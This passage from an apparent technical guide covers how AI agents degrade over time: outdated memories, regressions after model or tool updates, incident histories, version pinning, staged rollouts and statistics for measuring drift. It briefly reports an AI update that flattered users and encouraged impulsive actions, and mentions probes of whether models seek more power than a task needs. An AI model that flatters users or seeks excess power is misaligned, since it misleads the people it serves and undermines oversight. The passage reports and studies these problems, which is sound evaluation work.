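Together they make up the 45 per cent of questions it got wrong. The developer should start with the search step because it accounts for more than half of the errors. Better notes could recover another 15 points, but only if the search step also finds them.

For memories without a search step, Zhu and colleagues skip the second condition and check whether the right answer was in the memory text. They count a missing answer as a writing error and one the agent overlooked as a retrieval error.

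In one timeline, six of seven systems gave the same wrong answer, naming the bank connected to another person's finance app instead of the one connected to the user's. With perfect retrieval, three of them answered correctly. The other three had lost the information they needed when writing to memory. Mem0, for example, had stored a note that "it" integrates with StarlingBank, without recording what "it" was.

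The method identifies a likely stage, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim it proves the cause. It also understates use errors, because perfect context is short and clean. When the researchers mixed the same evidence into what Mem0 had returned, use errors at session 50 rose from 2 to 20 per cent.

These stages explain why a better model helps some agents much more than others. The table shows accuracy on plain facts at session 50.

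| Memory | GPT-4o mini | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 8% | 94% |
| Self-managed notebook | 19% | 87% |
| Naive RAG | 58% | 62% |
| Consolidating | 7% | 2% |

In Naive RAG, the model writes nothing and reads only what the search returns, so a better model can't use passages the search misses. In the self-managed notebook, the model also decides what to keep, so a better model improves the memory itself. Consolidating still performs poorly because its word limit is equally tight for both models. Replacing only the model that writes the memory similarly made a large difference to some rewriting memories and almost none to the searchable ones.

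The first row of the table suggests that an agent with a good enough model can do without a memory system for 50 sessions, if its developer can afford to send about 122,000 tokens with every request. An assistant that reads email all day would soon have too much history for this approach.

### Questions are easier than tasks

Most AgingBench questions name the thing they ask for, such as "Who is my current nutritionist?", but real requests are less direct. When Zhu and colleagues asked for an email to the nutritionist about a meal plan, accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. The agent had to work out that it needed a name, and what to search for. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, but used someone else's details, left the name out or put in a placeholder. Only a minority asked the user. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat scores on direct questions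 as a rough upper bound on reliability in use.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap using 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. Each scenario included a direct question (does the user still cycle to work?), an ordinary task (suggest a commute for this week) and a request with a false premise (since the user cycles every day, plan the bike's maintenance). The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, scored 55.2 per cent overall.

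| Request | Remark concerns the same fact | Remark affects the fact indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary task | 71% | 55% |
| False premise | 30% | 14% |

Chao and colleagues also built a memory system, CUPMEM, that checks which old entries are still valid whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent, but most of the improvement was on direct questions and false premises. On ordinary tasks it reached only 32 and 43 per cent, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro. A probe set made up of direct questions would therefore overstate both systems' performance. The office assistant's probe set should also include requests such as "send the June invoice to the usual address", given after the client has moved.

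### Memories that agree with each other but not with the world

Sometimes the world changes and the agent receives no message about it. If a booking website moves a button, the agent's memories of the old layout are still consistent with each other, so the agent can't find the error by rereading them.

*GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) tested the effect of outdated memories on an agent using a simulated online shop. After pressing "Buy Now", the agent had to choose the right button among decoys, and it learned from experience which one worked. When the researchers changed which button worked, the success rate of a GPT-4o agent fell from 80–85 per cent to zero with three of four memory designs, and to 20 per cent with the fourth.

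Their remedy, a software module also called GLOVE, uses each stored experience as a prediction. An experience records that in situation *s*, action *a* led to outcome *s′*. A new outcome counts as surprising if

P̂(s′ | s, a) < ε

where P̂ is the share of earlier attempts that ended in the same way and ε is a small threshold. After a set number of surprises in a row, the module repeats the action, deletes the old records and stores the new outcomes. In the online shop, this brought success back to between 85 and 95 per cent, though each figure comes from only 20 rounds.

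Storing the latest outcome may not be enough, because agents avoid actions that failed before. In a grid game, an agent had recorded that moving down led into a hole. The layout then changed and made the move safe, but the agent never tried it in 381 moves. When every method could use 310 interactions after the changes, GLOVE succeeded 31 times and the best simpler method 18 times. Similarly, an office assistant that noted in March that the mail tool rejects large attachments could keep splitting files long after the limit was removed.

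Repeating an action is harmless in a game, but an assistant can't send the same invoice over and over to see what happens. If the outcome is always the same, one repeat is enough. If it varies among K possible outcomes, Yin and Du show that

n ≥ 2 · (K · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / d²

repeats are sufficient to estimate the probabilities with a total error of at most d, except with probability δ. For two outcomes, a total error of 0.2 and 95 per cent confidence, this comes to 220 repeats.

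When an action is unsafe to repeat, GLOVE sets the doubtful memory aside and waits for similar situations to arise on their own. In the grid game, this delayed recovery from episode 26 to episode 32 after one change and from episode 45 to episode 54 after the next. An office assistant might wait much longer, because it may invoice a particular client only once a month. The assistant also needs some sign that the old memory is wrong. It gets none if a client's old address still accepts mail that nobody reads, and Yin and Du acknowledge that no method based on experience can detect this kind of change.

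## Post-update regressions: what breaks when a part is replaced

Memories can go out of date while an agent's software stays the same. Developers and providers also change the software, usually to improve it, and an update can break tasks the agent used to handle. Any of six parts of the office assistant could change:

- Model: the provider releases a successor, which reads the manager's instructions more literally.
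- System prompt: a new line asks for shorter replies, and the assistant stops attaching agendas.
- Tool: the calendar starts requiring an end time instead of a duration.
- Retrieval index: the developers adopt a new embedding model, which turns text into numbers for similarity search. They have to convert every stored note again, because the two models' numbers aren't comparable.
- Memory format: new notes have a field for the client's name. Old notes leave it empty, so a search limited to one client skips them.
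- Serving software: the provider changes the programs or hardware that run the model, but keeps its weights and name.

### How an average hides broken tasks

Suppose the developers run the same 1,000 test tasks on the old and new versions of the assistant, and accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 750 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 90 | 110 |

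The update fixed 90 tasks and broke 50. A task that was right before an update and wrong after it is called a negative flip. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, define the negative flip rate as

NFR = P(new version wrong | old version right)

Here it is 50 / 800, or about 6 per cent. The manager has already learned to do the 90 tasks by hand, so may care more about the 50.

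The table is a paired comparison, because both versions attempted the same tasks. McNemar's test uses only the tasks on which they differ. With *b* broken tasks and *c* fixed ones, it computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The test statistic is 40² / 140, or 11.4. If the update made no overall difference, it would exceed 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the improvement is very unlikely to be luck. Testing both versions on the same tasks also makes the comparison more precise. With a different set of 1,000 tasks for each version, the standard error of the four-point gain would have been 1.7 points instead of 1.2. With only 200 tasks, of which the update broke 10 and fixed 18, the statistic would be 2.3, which is inconclusive.

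McNemar's test shows only whether one version is better overall. An update that broke 200 tasks and fixed 200 others would have a test statistic of zero, so developers also need to read the list of broken tasks. If 20 of 50 broken tasks involve sending invoices, they should probably hold the update back, even if the average score looks good.

### Separating real regressions from chance

An agent that varies from run to run will produce negative flips even if nobody updates it. If it succeeds at a task 90 per cent of the time, one in ten of its successes will become a failure on a rerun. The simplest safeguard is to run the old version twice and count the flips between the two runs. Only flips beyond that number are evidence against the update.

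*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used repeated runs to look for real changes in performance on individual questions between model versions. Four small models answered 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Cacioli then divided the change in each question's success rate by an estimate of its measurement error, a method clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has really improved. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, while performance reliably improved on 11.0 per cent of questions and reliably declined on 10.3 per cent. Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 in physics and better in law, economics and psychology. Qwen3 did worse than Qwen2.5 in law and better in the other three subjects.

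Comparing a single run of each Llama version did not detect these changes well. It flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those had not changed reliably, and it missed 179 of the 425 that had.

The figure of 179 is probably too high, because it counts any shift of at least two answers in ten as a reliable change. A question that both versions get right half the time would shift that much by chance in about half of all comparisons. But among the questions counted as changed, 71 per cent for Llama and 84 per cent for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten, which chance alone rarely produces.

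Chance is less of a problem in regression tests, which use tasks that the old version nearly always passes. If the assistant has booked a plain one-hour meeting correctly in 50 out of 50 runs, two failures in the first five runs after an update are a clear warning.

### How much breaks when the model changes

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in real updates of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word.

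| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Broken, out of those right before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 277 of 951 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (competition problems) | +1.8 | 248 of 449 (55%) |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | MATH | +19.6 | 152 of 2,510 (6%) |
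| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MBPP (short programs) | +2.8 | 40 of 296 (14%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |

An update can greatly improve a model's overall accuracy and still introduce many new errors. Gemma 2 scored 14 points higher than its predecessor on MMLU-Pro but missed a quarter of the questions its predecessor had answered correctly.

The rates near 30 per cent overstate the danger for a capable agent doing routine work. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without reasoning and got most of them wrong, so some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses, which almost any change could undo. On GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 was right about nine times in ten, the update broke only 3 per cent of its correct answers. The office assistant's routine tasks are probably closer to this case.

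Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which answers an update would break. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's own confidence predicted this well among questions the old model had answered correctly, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85. But in deployment nobody knows which questions those are, and over all questions the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.63.

Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10 per cent of requests back to the old model. In one of three trials, this repaired 5 of 17 broken programming tasks and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. In the other two, correct answers lost by going back cancelled out or slightly outweighed the repairs. The developer would also have to keep both models running. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a developer would probably see smaller gains.

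Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its successor, Sonnet 5, in a coding assistant. Each model ran 15 scenarios five times.

| Measure | Sonnet 4.6 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: attempted the right task | 75% | 75% |
| Architecture: followed established conventions | 90% | 78% |
| Code upgrades: attempted the right task | 60% | 100% |
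| Code upgrades: configuration correct | 0% | 0% |
| Code upgrades: average cost per run | $0.55 | $2.01 |

If Microsoft had pooled all the runs and checked only whether the agent attempted the right task, the score would have risen from 72 to 80 per cent, with no sign that the architecture work had got worse.

The jump from 60 to 100 per cent on code upgrades comes mostly from one scenario. Sonnet 4.6 failed six of its 15 runs, five of them in that scenario, where it installed version 1.22.1 of a package instead of the requested 1.22.0. A language model graded the results, and both models ran at their default reasoning settings, which may not be equivalent. Still, the decline on architecture probably isn't due to one odd task, because Sonnet 4.6 matched or beat its successor in eight of the nine architecture scenarios with usable output.

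### A new model with an old memory

Comparisons like these start both models without an existing memory, but a new model in a long-running agent takes over the memory that the old model wrote. Zhu and colleagues tested one part of this handover in AgingBench. After session 30, they replaced the model that writes the memory but kept the model that reads it and answers questions. By session 50, some memories had lost many more facts than in matching runs without the replacement.

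The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of stored facts that survived for the three designs that keep the whole memory in the prompt.

| Writer replaced | Self-managed notebook | Summarize | Consolidating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini by GPT-6 Luna | +21 | +3 | −7 |
| GPT-6 Luna by GPT-4o mini | −18 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 by Haiku 5.5 | +1 | −22 | −64 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 by Haiku 4.5 | 0 | +5 | +4 |

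The worst loss came when Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5. The upgrade erased 64 per cent of the stored facts that would otherwise have survived. In runs with a single model throughout, this design lost 88 per cent of facts with Haiku 5.5 and 30 per cent with Haiku 4.5. The newer model evidently keeps fewer details when it condenses text, and it condensed its predecessor's notes in the same way.

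Some of the smaller differences are uncertain. The 24-point loss has a standard error of about 12 points, because results varied widely between the 18 timelines.

In the seven designs that store searchable text or notes, replacing the writer changed the share of surviving facts by at most 3 points. This is reassuring, but the test design partly explains it. Users stated all the tested facts in the first eight sessions, and a system that seldom rewrites old entries gives a new writer little chance to lose them. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test replacing the embedding model behind the search index, which could damage a searchable memory more.

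Because the reader stayed the same, the experiment doesn't show how well a new model understands old notes. A note's wording alone can cause errors. In the AgingBench run with VelvetEssence, GPT-4o mini's notebook listed this cosmetics brand as a "store", so the agent named a neighbour's brand even before it deleted the note. A new model would have to work from the same misleading word.

An old memory can also contain advice that suited only the old model. If the previous model often confused time zones, the office assistant's notes might include "always confirm the time zone with the client". A better model may follow this note and question every client unnecessarily. Anthropic had a similar problem with prompts in April 2026. The line limiting reply length was meant for Opus 4.7, a wordy model, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic now restricts such changes to the model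 they were written for. Few memory systems are likely to record which model a note was written for.

Before an upgrade, developers should test the new model both with a copy of the assistant's current memory and with an empty memory. If the memory system rewrites its notes, developers should also have the new model process a few weeks of past mail using that copy, then check which facts remain in the notes.

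### Updates that went wrong, and how long they lasted

Developers' reports show how such problems get past testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) covers an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive actions. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the software that served its models in August and September 2025. That October, OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found several small problems but no single large one. A Codex user, Fitch, later traced a fault the investigation had missed. The table also includes the three changes to Claude Code from spring 2026.

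| What changed | Released | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training | 24 April 2025 | 29 April 2025 | 5 |
| Routing of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Claude's word-by-word text generation | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| How Codex starts other programs | 1 October 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 100 |
| Claude Code's default reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
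| Claude Code's clearing of old reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Claude Code's limit on reply length | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

These durations probably understate the problem, because the list can't include regressions that nobody has found.

OpenAI's pre-release tests missed the flattery because none of them measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users liked the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the other results. Several changes that each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together, so testing each one separately might not have been enough. Anthropic likewise reports that its limit on reply length, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding.

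The routing fault shows how an average over requests can hide harm. At first it sent 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Even if all of those requests had failed, the average success rate would have fallen by at most 0.8 points, less than the standard error of a test with 1,000 requests and a 90 per cent success rate. The effect on individual users could be much worse, because once one request had gone to the wrong server, that user's later requests usually went there too. A later change to load balancing raised the misrouted share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

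Anthropic adds that its evaluations missed the degradation partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result counts such a recovery as a success. Counting retries and tool calls per task might reveal the problem earlier.

Other faults appeared only in conditions that the tests didn't reproduce. The idle-session bug in Claude Code got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause then took more than a week.

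The Codex fault removed settings that programs use to find their software libraries, so some of the tools that Codex started became very slow. During the October investigation, OpenAI ran evaluations on every command-line version from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty 0.43, and found no regression. The test machines may not have depended on the missing settings.

User complaints did much to expose these problems, although Anthropic found early reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Complaints are less likely to expose a regression in an office assistant with only one manager, who may conclude that it always handled invoices poorly.

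### What pinning a model version prevents

Developers often guard against regressions by pinning the model version. The agent then requests a specific model by its full version name rather than the provider's latest model. This lets developers test a successor alongside the current model and choose when to switch.

The best-known example of an unannounced change comes from 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested ChatGPT's models in March and again in June. Cacioli recounts that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that an early version of the test had contained only primes, so a model that answered "not prime" more often would appear to have become much worse at the task. In their view, the model's behaviour had changed but its ability might not have. This distinction matters to a developer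 interpreting a lower score, but software that relied on the old behaviour breaks in either case.

Pinning prevents a model's weights from changing silently, but the same weights can behave differently on different serving software or hardware. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic has said it doesn't change a released model's weights without giving it a new version number. But a faulty update to the serving software made some of Opus 4.1's responses worse for 56.5 hours in August 2025, and pinning the model would not have prevented this. OpenAI's Codex team also found slightly worse performance on some of its older hardware, which it then removed.

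A provider can also expose a fault by removing an old workaround. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes discarded the most probable next word. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips. The compiler fault appeared only under some conditions, and could depend on whether the engineers had debugging tools switched on.

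Pinning the model doesn't stop the rest of the harness from changing. The three Claude Code changes of 2026 didn't affect Anthropic's API, so a developer who used the same models with their own prompts and tools would have avoided all three. Someone who used Claude Code itself would have had to pin its version too, and even that can't prevent changes made on the provider's side.

Providers eventually retire old models, so pinning a version only postpones an upgrade. A developer who waits two years may have to replace the model, prompts and tools at once, which makes any regression harder to trace.

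### Releasing in stages and going back

A staged release limits how many people an undetected regression can harm. Developers first run both versions on the same test tasks, then give the new version to a small share of users. They watch it for a set time, called a soak period, before releasing it to everyone. After the Claude Code incidents, Anthropic said it would add soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. It also said it would run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt and have more of its staff use the same version as the public.

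The soak period must be long enough for a regression to show. Suppose the office assistant has many customers and usually fails on 8 per cent of tasks. If its developers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 12 per cent, and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they need about 325 tasks. That takes nearly a week if the new version handles 50 tasks a day. A bug that affects only sessions idle for an hour might take much longer to show, unless the developers deliberately test idle sessions.

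A staged release detects only what the developers measure. OpenAI tried its GPT-4o update on a small group first, and the group's approval was one reason OpenAI released it. Anthropic also released changes to small groups first in 2025 but still missed the serving faults.

When a regression appears, the quickest remedy is usually to roll back to the previous version. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the old model, which it could do because it still had a working copy.

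Undoing an update is harder when the agent has a memory. Suppose a new model has been rewriting the office assistant's notes for two weeks and has dropped the condition that invoices never go out before the fifth of the month. Restoring the old model won't bring that condition back, so the developers also need a snapshot of the memory from just before the update. But if they replace the current memory with the snapshot, the assistant will lose everything it learned in those two weeks.

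The log of original messages used to correct false notes can also fill this gap. After restoring the snapshot, operators have the old model process the two weeks of logged messages and write new notes, with its tools disconnected so that it doesn't send any email twice. The log also needs to include what the assistant did in those weeks. Otherwise the restored assistant will have no record of sending the June invoice and may send it again.

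## Drift slope: measuring the rate of change

A developer can compare an agent before and after an update with two tests, but needs a series of tests to measure the speed of a gradual change, such as a memory filling up with similar notes. The drift slope is the average change in a measured quantity per week, per task or per stored entry. If the office assistant's success rate falls from 90 to 85 per cent in five weeks, its drift slope is −1 percentage point per week. The developer can also calculate a drift slope for the assistant's calibration error or the share of its memory that is false.

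### Weeks, tasks or stored entries

The best unit for measuring the rate of drift is the one that tracks its cause. Outdated facts build up week by week, because clients move offices whether or not the assistant is busy. Habits copied from earlier work build up with each task, and memory becomes more crowded with each stored entry.

The choice of unit matters when the pace of work changes. Suppose the assistant stores 250 notes a week and loses 1 point a week because of crowding, which is 4 points per 1,000 notes. In August the manager is away, and the assistant stores only 50 notes a week. The loss should slow to 0.2 points a week, but a developer who measured drift per week would still expect 1 point.

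As long as the assistant stores 250 notes every week, elapsed time and the number of stored notes grow together, so the developer can't tell from its scores which one causes the drift. To separate them, the developer can run the same probes on the same day against two copies of the memory, one of them padded with several months' worth of extra notes. Any difference in scores must then come from the amount stored.

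Each result also has two dates. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that interviews job applicants. They used the interview date to date the agent's condition and the reviewer's sign-off date to mark when the firm could have known about it. For half of a typical batch, the sign-off came about a week after the interview.

### The slope and its standard error

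With scores y_i from checks at times t_i, the usual estimate of the slope comes from the best-fitting straight line:

b = Σ_i (t_i − t̄)(y_i − ȳ) / Σ_i (t_i − t̄)²

Its standard error depends on σ, the sampling error of a single check, and on how widely the checks are spread in time:

SE(b) = σ / √[Σ_i (t_i − t̄)²]

Suppose the developers give the assistant 200 new probes every week for six weeks, and it succeeds on about 90 per cent. Each weekly success rate has a standard error of √(0.9 · 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points. For checks at weeks 0 to 5, the squared deviations from the mean week sum to 17.5, so the slope has a standard error of 2.1 / √17.5, or about 0.5 points a week. A real loss of 1 point a week is only two standard errors from zero, so the developers would detect it about half the time.

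*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) defines the smallest detectable change as one that a test would catch 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the assistant, this is 1.4 points a week, so it could drop from 90 to 83 per cent by the sixth check before the developers could count on noticing.

| Design, with new probes at every check | Standard error (points a week) | Smallest detectable loss (points a week) |
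|---|---|---|
| 200 probes a week, 6 checks | 0.51 | 1.4 |
| 400 probes a week, 6 checks | 0.36 | 1.0 |
| 200 probes twice a week, 11 checks in the same five weeks | 0.40 | 1.1 |
| 200 probes a week, 12 checks | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| 600 probes at the start and 600 five weeks later | 0.35 | 1.0 |

Twelve weekly checks of 200 probes take as many attempts as six weekly checks of 400, but they halve the standard error of the slope because they cover a longer period. However, a declining assistant stays in use for another six weeks. Testing only at the start and the end is also efficient, but it doesn't show what happened in between.

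### Trends, wandering and jumps

What happened in between matters because three quite different histories can produce the same slope:

- Steady trend: the agent loses about the same amount every week. The developer can extend the line into the future.
- Movement without direction: the agent gets a little better or worse each week, with no tendency either way. The latest score is the best forecast, and confidence in it fades with time.
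- Sudden jump: one event, such as an update, changes the agent's performance, which then stays at the new level. The developer needs the date and the cause, and the slope is of no use for forecasting.

The second pattern is a random walk. If θ_t is the agent's true success rate in week *t*, then

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t, with Var(η_t) = q

Here η_t is the random movement in week t and q is the drift variance. After *h* weeks the agent has typically moved by √(q·h), so it takes four times as long to move twice as far.

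Fitting a line can easily make a jump look like a trend. If the assistant scores 92, 92, 92, 87, 87 and 87 per cent in six weekly checks, the fitted slope is −1.3 points a week, about two and a half standard errors from zero. Extending the line to week 10 gives a predicted score of 80 per cent. But the assistant may have lost five points in a single update and stayed at 87 since.

A random walk can also look like a trend. According to *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, time appears to explain about 44 per cent of the variation in a random walk with no trend, however long the series is. *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (Phillips and Durlauf, 1988) showed that standard F tests are poor at distinguishing random walks from trends.

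More checks make this mistake more likely. Suppose the assistant's true success rate moves up or down at random by about 1 point a week, and the developers judge the slope by the standard error above, which accounts only for sampling error. A test designed to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time would then falsely detect a trend in 15 per cent of cases after six weekly checks and in 34 per cent after twelve.

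To estimate the drift variance, the developers can compare pairs of checks that are *k* weeks apart. In a random walk, the differences between them have variance

Var(y_{t+k} − y_t) = q·k + 2σ²

Sampling error adds the same variance to the difference between two checks' scores however far apart the checks are, while wandering adds more as the gap widens. With 200 new probes per check and a drift variance of 1 squared point per week, the variance of the difference is 10 for checks one week apart and 9 for an agent that isn't moving, an increase too small to detect. For checks 12 weeks apart it is 21 compared with 9, but one agent supplies only a few non-overlapping 12-week gaps in a year. A steady trend changes the average difference but not its variance.

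Jumps are easier to confirm. If most of the change falls between two neighbouring checks, the developers can restore the agent's earlier version and memory snapshot, run the same probes again, and see whether the old score comes back.

### What repeated probes gain, and how they wear out

Using new probes at every check adds noise, because some weeks' tasks are harder than others. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this data noise from prediction noise, which is the variation in a model's answers to the same question. Repeating the same probes removes data noise from the comparison over time, and running each probe several times at each check reduces prediction noise.

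For the office assistant, suppose that 160 of the 200 probes are so easy that it always passes, and it passes the other 40 half the time. Its average is still 90 per cent. With six weekly checks, the slope's standard error depends on the design as follows:

| Probes | One run each | Five runs each |
|---|---|---|
| New at every check | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| The same at every check | 0.38 | 0.17 |

By running each of the same probes five times, the developers could reliably detect a loss of about half a point a week. Wang reports similar gains in sensitivity for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, a difference must reach 11 points to be significant if the analysis ignores the pairing, 8 points if it uses the pairing, and 2 to 4 points if it also averages over many runs.

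These gains apply to the change on those 200 tasks, but the developers care about all the assistant's work. If a 5-point loss comes from ten probes that went from always passing to always failing, the loss on the probe set is practically certain. But a different 200 tasks would have included more or fewer tasks that fail this way, so the estimated loss across all the assistant's work has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Wang warns that repeating tests on the same questions hides this uncertainty. *The Moving Target* (2026), which tracks three generations of four open model families, uses fixed sets of 200 items per benchmark and acknowledges that it doesn't measure the uncertainty from choosing those items.

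Rewording a question doesn't create a new independent probe. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task needs, with six versions of each. These count as 30 independent items, not 180, because a model tends to answer all versions of a question alike. Halving the smallest detectable change would take four times as many questions.

As with updates, running an unchanged agent twice shows how much of a difference in scores is due to chance. Kaplan asked each of 40 model configurations every question twice. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points, and the difference was statistically significant in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. The language model that graded the answers caused only 2 to 16 per cent of the variability, so more questions would have reduced it much more than a better grader.

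Repeated probes become less reliable if the agent stores them in its memory, a new model's training data includes them, or developers adjust the prompt until those particular tasks pass. Running the probes against a memory snapshot prevents the memory problem.

Some evidence supports the second route. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave models research proposals based on submissions to machine-learning conferences. Qwen 3.5 identified 12 per cent of them, and its successor, Qwen 3.6, identified 29 per cent. This is a reason for caution about any probe set that has been public for a while, although recognising a proposal doesn't prove that it was in the training data.

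Wear is dangerous because it can hide decline. If the assistant normally fails 20 of the 200 probes and learns the answers to ten of them over five weeks, its score gains 5 points, which would cancel a real loss of 1 point a week. Developers can guard against this by drawing twice as many probes as they need at the start and keeping half in reserve. If the assistant later does much better on the probes in use than on the reserve, the ones in use have probably leaked. But with 200 probes in each half and one run of each, only a gap of about 8 points or more would show up reliably.

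### Slopes that come from the measurement

A slope can also appear when the agent hasn't changed, for example because its mix of tasks has. Suppose the assistant succeeds on 95 per cent of easy tasks and 70 per cent of hard ones. In March, a fifth of its tasks are hard, so its overall success rate is 90 per cent. By August, two-fifths are hard, and the rate is 85 per cent. The developers can correct for this by calculating the success rate for each kind of task and averaging the rates in March's proportions, but only if somebody recorded which tasks were hard. Fixed probes avoid the problem, and running them both with and without memory shows how much of any remaining change comes from memory.

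Each test must also run the agent in the same way. *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) measured how often a Claude command-line agent declined to answer challenges on an online forum about building computers. It declined 32 per cent of the time under the default model name, but 7 to 11 per cent when the researchers specified the exact version. They recommend keeping the model snapshot, the name used to request it, the surrounding software and the system prompt the same.

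The reasoning setting can matter even more. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained only on good advice. The two gave acceptable answers to the questions about power and resources about equally often with reasoning on, but with reasoning off, the model trained on mostly harmful advice did so 30 percentage points less often. A developer who changed this setting between two checks could mistake an old problem for a new one.

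Changes to the test have similar effects. If the developers corrected errors like those in τ-bench's airline tasks halfway through a series, the agent's score would rise at once. If they have kept the agent's earlier answers, they can mark them again with the corrected key. When they replace probes, they should run the old and new ones together at one check to measure how much harder or easier the new set is.

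Finally, the grader may change. If a grader who is 4 points stricter takes over at the fourth of six weekly checks, an unchanged agent will show a slope of about −1 point a week.

### A flat trend that hid an improvement

Zhang and Esposito found the opposite error in real data, where a stricter reviewer concealed an improvement. They studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts roughly 32,000 to 91,000 job interviews a week for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings in 14 batches, about two weeks apart. They used a checklist with nine groups of items, such as response delays, sound quality and conversation structure. The researchers averaged the nine scores into an index and measured its changes in standard deviations (SD) of the individual scores.

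The raw index was nearly flat, rising by 0.002 SD a month. But a second reviewer joined in late May and scored about half of each batch from then on. This reviewer's scores were 0.79 SD lower than the first reviewer's on the same batches.

A simpler example shows how a correction is possible. In April, reviewer A gives an agent an average of 80 points. In June, A scores half of the recordings and gives them an average of 84, while a new reviewer, B, gives the other half an average of 76. The overall average is 80 in both months. If the recordings were assigned at random, the 8-point gap in June must come from the reviewers, since both were judging the same agent at the same time. A scored in both months, so if A's standards stayed the same, the rise from 80 to 84 must come from the agent.

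Zhang and Esposito write the score that reviewer *r* gives to recording *i* in batch *t* as

y_irt = θ_t + γ_r + ε_irt

where θ_t is the agent's reliability at the time, γ_r is the reviewer's leniency or strictness, and ε_irt is everything peculiar to that recording. Comparing reviewers within a batch cancels θ_t and leaves the difference between their γ values. Comparing one reviewer's scores across batches cancels γ_r and leaves the change in the agent. If B had simply replaced A, with no batch in common, nobody could have separated the two, short of asking B to score some old recordings.

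After this adjustment and some smoothing of the noise between batches, the index rose by 0.53 SD from March to August. From early May to August, the adjusted scores rose by 0.48 SD, but the change of reviewers lowered the raw average by 0.34, so it showed little of the improvement.

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's strictness stays constant, which was only roughly true. The gap between the two reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 SD across batches, a wider range than chance would explain. The best check is to use only the scores from reviewer A, who scored every batch. These rose by 0.124 SD a month, close to the adjusted figure of 0.102. However, neither figure would show whether both reviewers gradually became more lenient. Having A rescore some March recordings in August, without knowing their dates, would have tested for this.

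The researchers also compared the scores with support tickets, which didn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10 per cent a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and by 7 per cent a month relative to the estimated number of interviews. This supports the direction of the change but not its size, because people don't report every failure. The firm's applicants also changed over the summer, with fewer arriving through referrals, which could have affected both the interviews and the complaints.

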